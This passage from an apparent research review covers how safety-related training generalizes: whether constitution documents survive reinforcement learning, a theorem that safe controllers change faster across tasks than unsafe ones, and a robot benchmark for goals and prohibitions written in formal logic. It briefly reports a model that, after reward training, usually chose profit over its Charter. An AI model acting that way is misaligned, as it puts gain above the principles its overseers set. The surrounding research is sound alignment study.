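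It is also unclear whether the effects survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents persisted, and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that midtraining can still limit which lessons a model generalizes from later reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's experiment, the effects mostly faded. Baines and colleagues rewarded a model for assignments that fitted both the Charter and profit, without letting it reason first. After this training, the Charter documents made a difference of only about 8 percentage points, and the model usually chose profit. The rewards may explain the disagreement, because Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, while the others rewarded correct answers that were either unrelated to safety or consistent with both motives. None of these studies tested this explanation by changing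 only the reward.

### Whether safe behaviour is inherently harder to generalize

Better training methods may not remove the problem entirely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that the relationship between a task and the safe way to do it can be more complicated than the relationship between a task and the ordinary way to do it.

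Their theorem concerns a simple control problem. The state of a system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, changes at each step according to

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ,

where x is the state, u the controller's action and w a disturbance such as a gust of wind. A task is a matrix Q that says which deviations are costly, and another matrix, R, gives the cost of acting. For each task, the best controller multiplies the current state by some matrix K(Q). An "unsafe" controller does best on average, while a "safe" one does best against the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

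Suppose a learner knows the right controller for every training task and has to infer it for a new one. This is harder if small changes to the task require large changes to the controller. The Lipschitz constant measures the fastest such change:

Lip(K) = the largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ for any two different tasks.

Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / ( ‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖) ) × Lip(K_unsafe),

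where α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how A, B and R line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). For ‖A‖ = 0.02 it is about 8, so the safe controller can change at least eight times as fast as the unsafe one. For ‖A‖ = 0.2 it is 0.83, and the theorem no longer shows that safety is harder. In simulations, the safe controller changed faster in both kinds of case, and also when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

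A high Lipschitz constant makes generalization harder in many settings, but the theorem doesn't directly prove that a learner will fail. Slutzky and colleagues therefore also trained models to imitate a safe or an unsafe teacher. The table gives the difference between the model's actions and the teacher's, which is comparable only within a setting:

| Setting | Teacher | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
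|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated drone | safe (avoids forbidden areas) | 0.6 | 145 |
| | unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language model managing customer records | safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In the last setting, a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model imitated GPT-5.2. The safe teacher had instructions to take precautions, such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The safe teacher had more to do, but this alone does not explain the gap, because the small model copied both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks.

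These errors measure how far a model departs from its teacher, not how often it causes harm. The models also learned only by imitation, which Li and colleagues' results suggest is a weak way to teach safety, at least for Qwen2.5. Slutzky and colleagues did not test whether explaining the precautions would narrow the gap.

### Robots given new combinations of goals and prohibitions

Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, tested agents on instructions written in a formal logic, which leaves no doubt about what the agent must do. One instruction means "avoid green until you reach blue or magenta, then keep avoiding green until you reach yellow". The researchers compared five methods on instructions like those used in training and on new, more complex ones. These are the results for a simulated robot moving between coloured zones:

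| Method | Success: familiar | Success: new | Violations: familiar | Violations: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 21% | 40% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 9% | 11% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 6% | 15% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 9% | 13% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 1% | 1% |

Success and violations don't add up to 100%, because a robot can also run out of time.

LTL2Action takes the whole remaining instruction as input, so a new instruction can look unlike anything in its training. GenZ-LTL uses only the current step, a place to reach and places to avoid, and treats the ban on those places as a strict limit. A long new instruction then becomes a series of familiar steps. Bradley's image models similarly benefited when each part of the picture depended only on nearby conditions.

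The new instructions still consisted entirely of reaching and avoiding zones, which the robots had practised. Even GenZ-LTL succeeded less often on longer instructions with more zones to avoid, although it still had the fewest violations. It also needs someone to translate the instruction into logic first, and safety rules written in ordinary language rarely divide neatly into steps.
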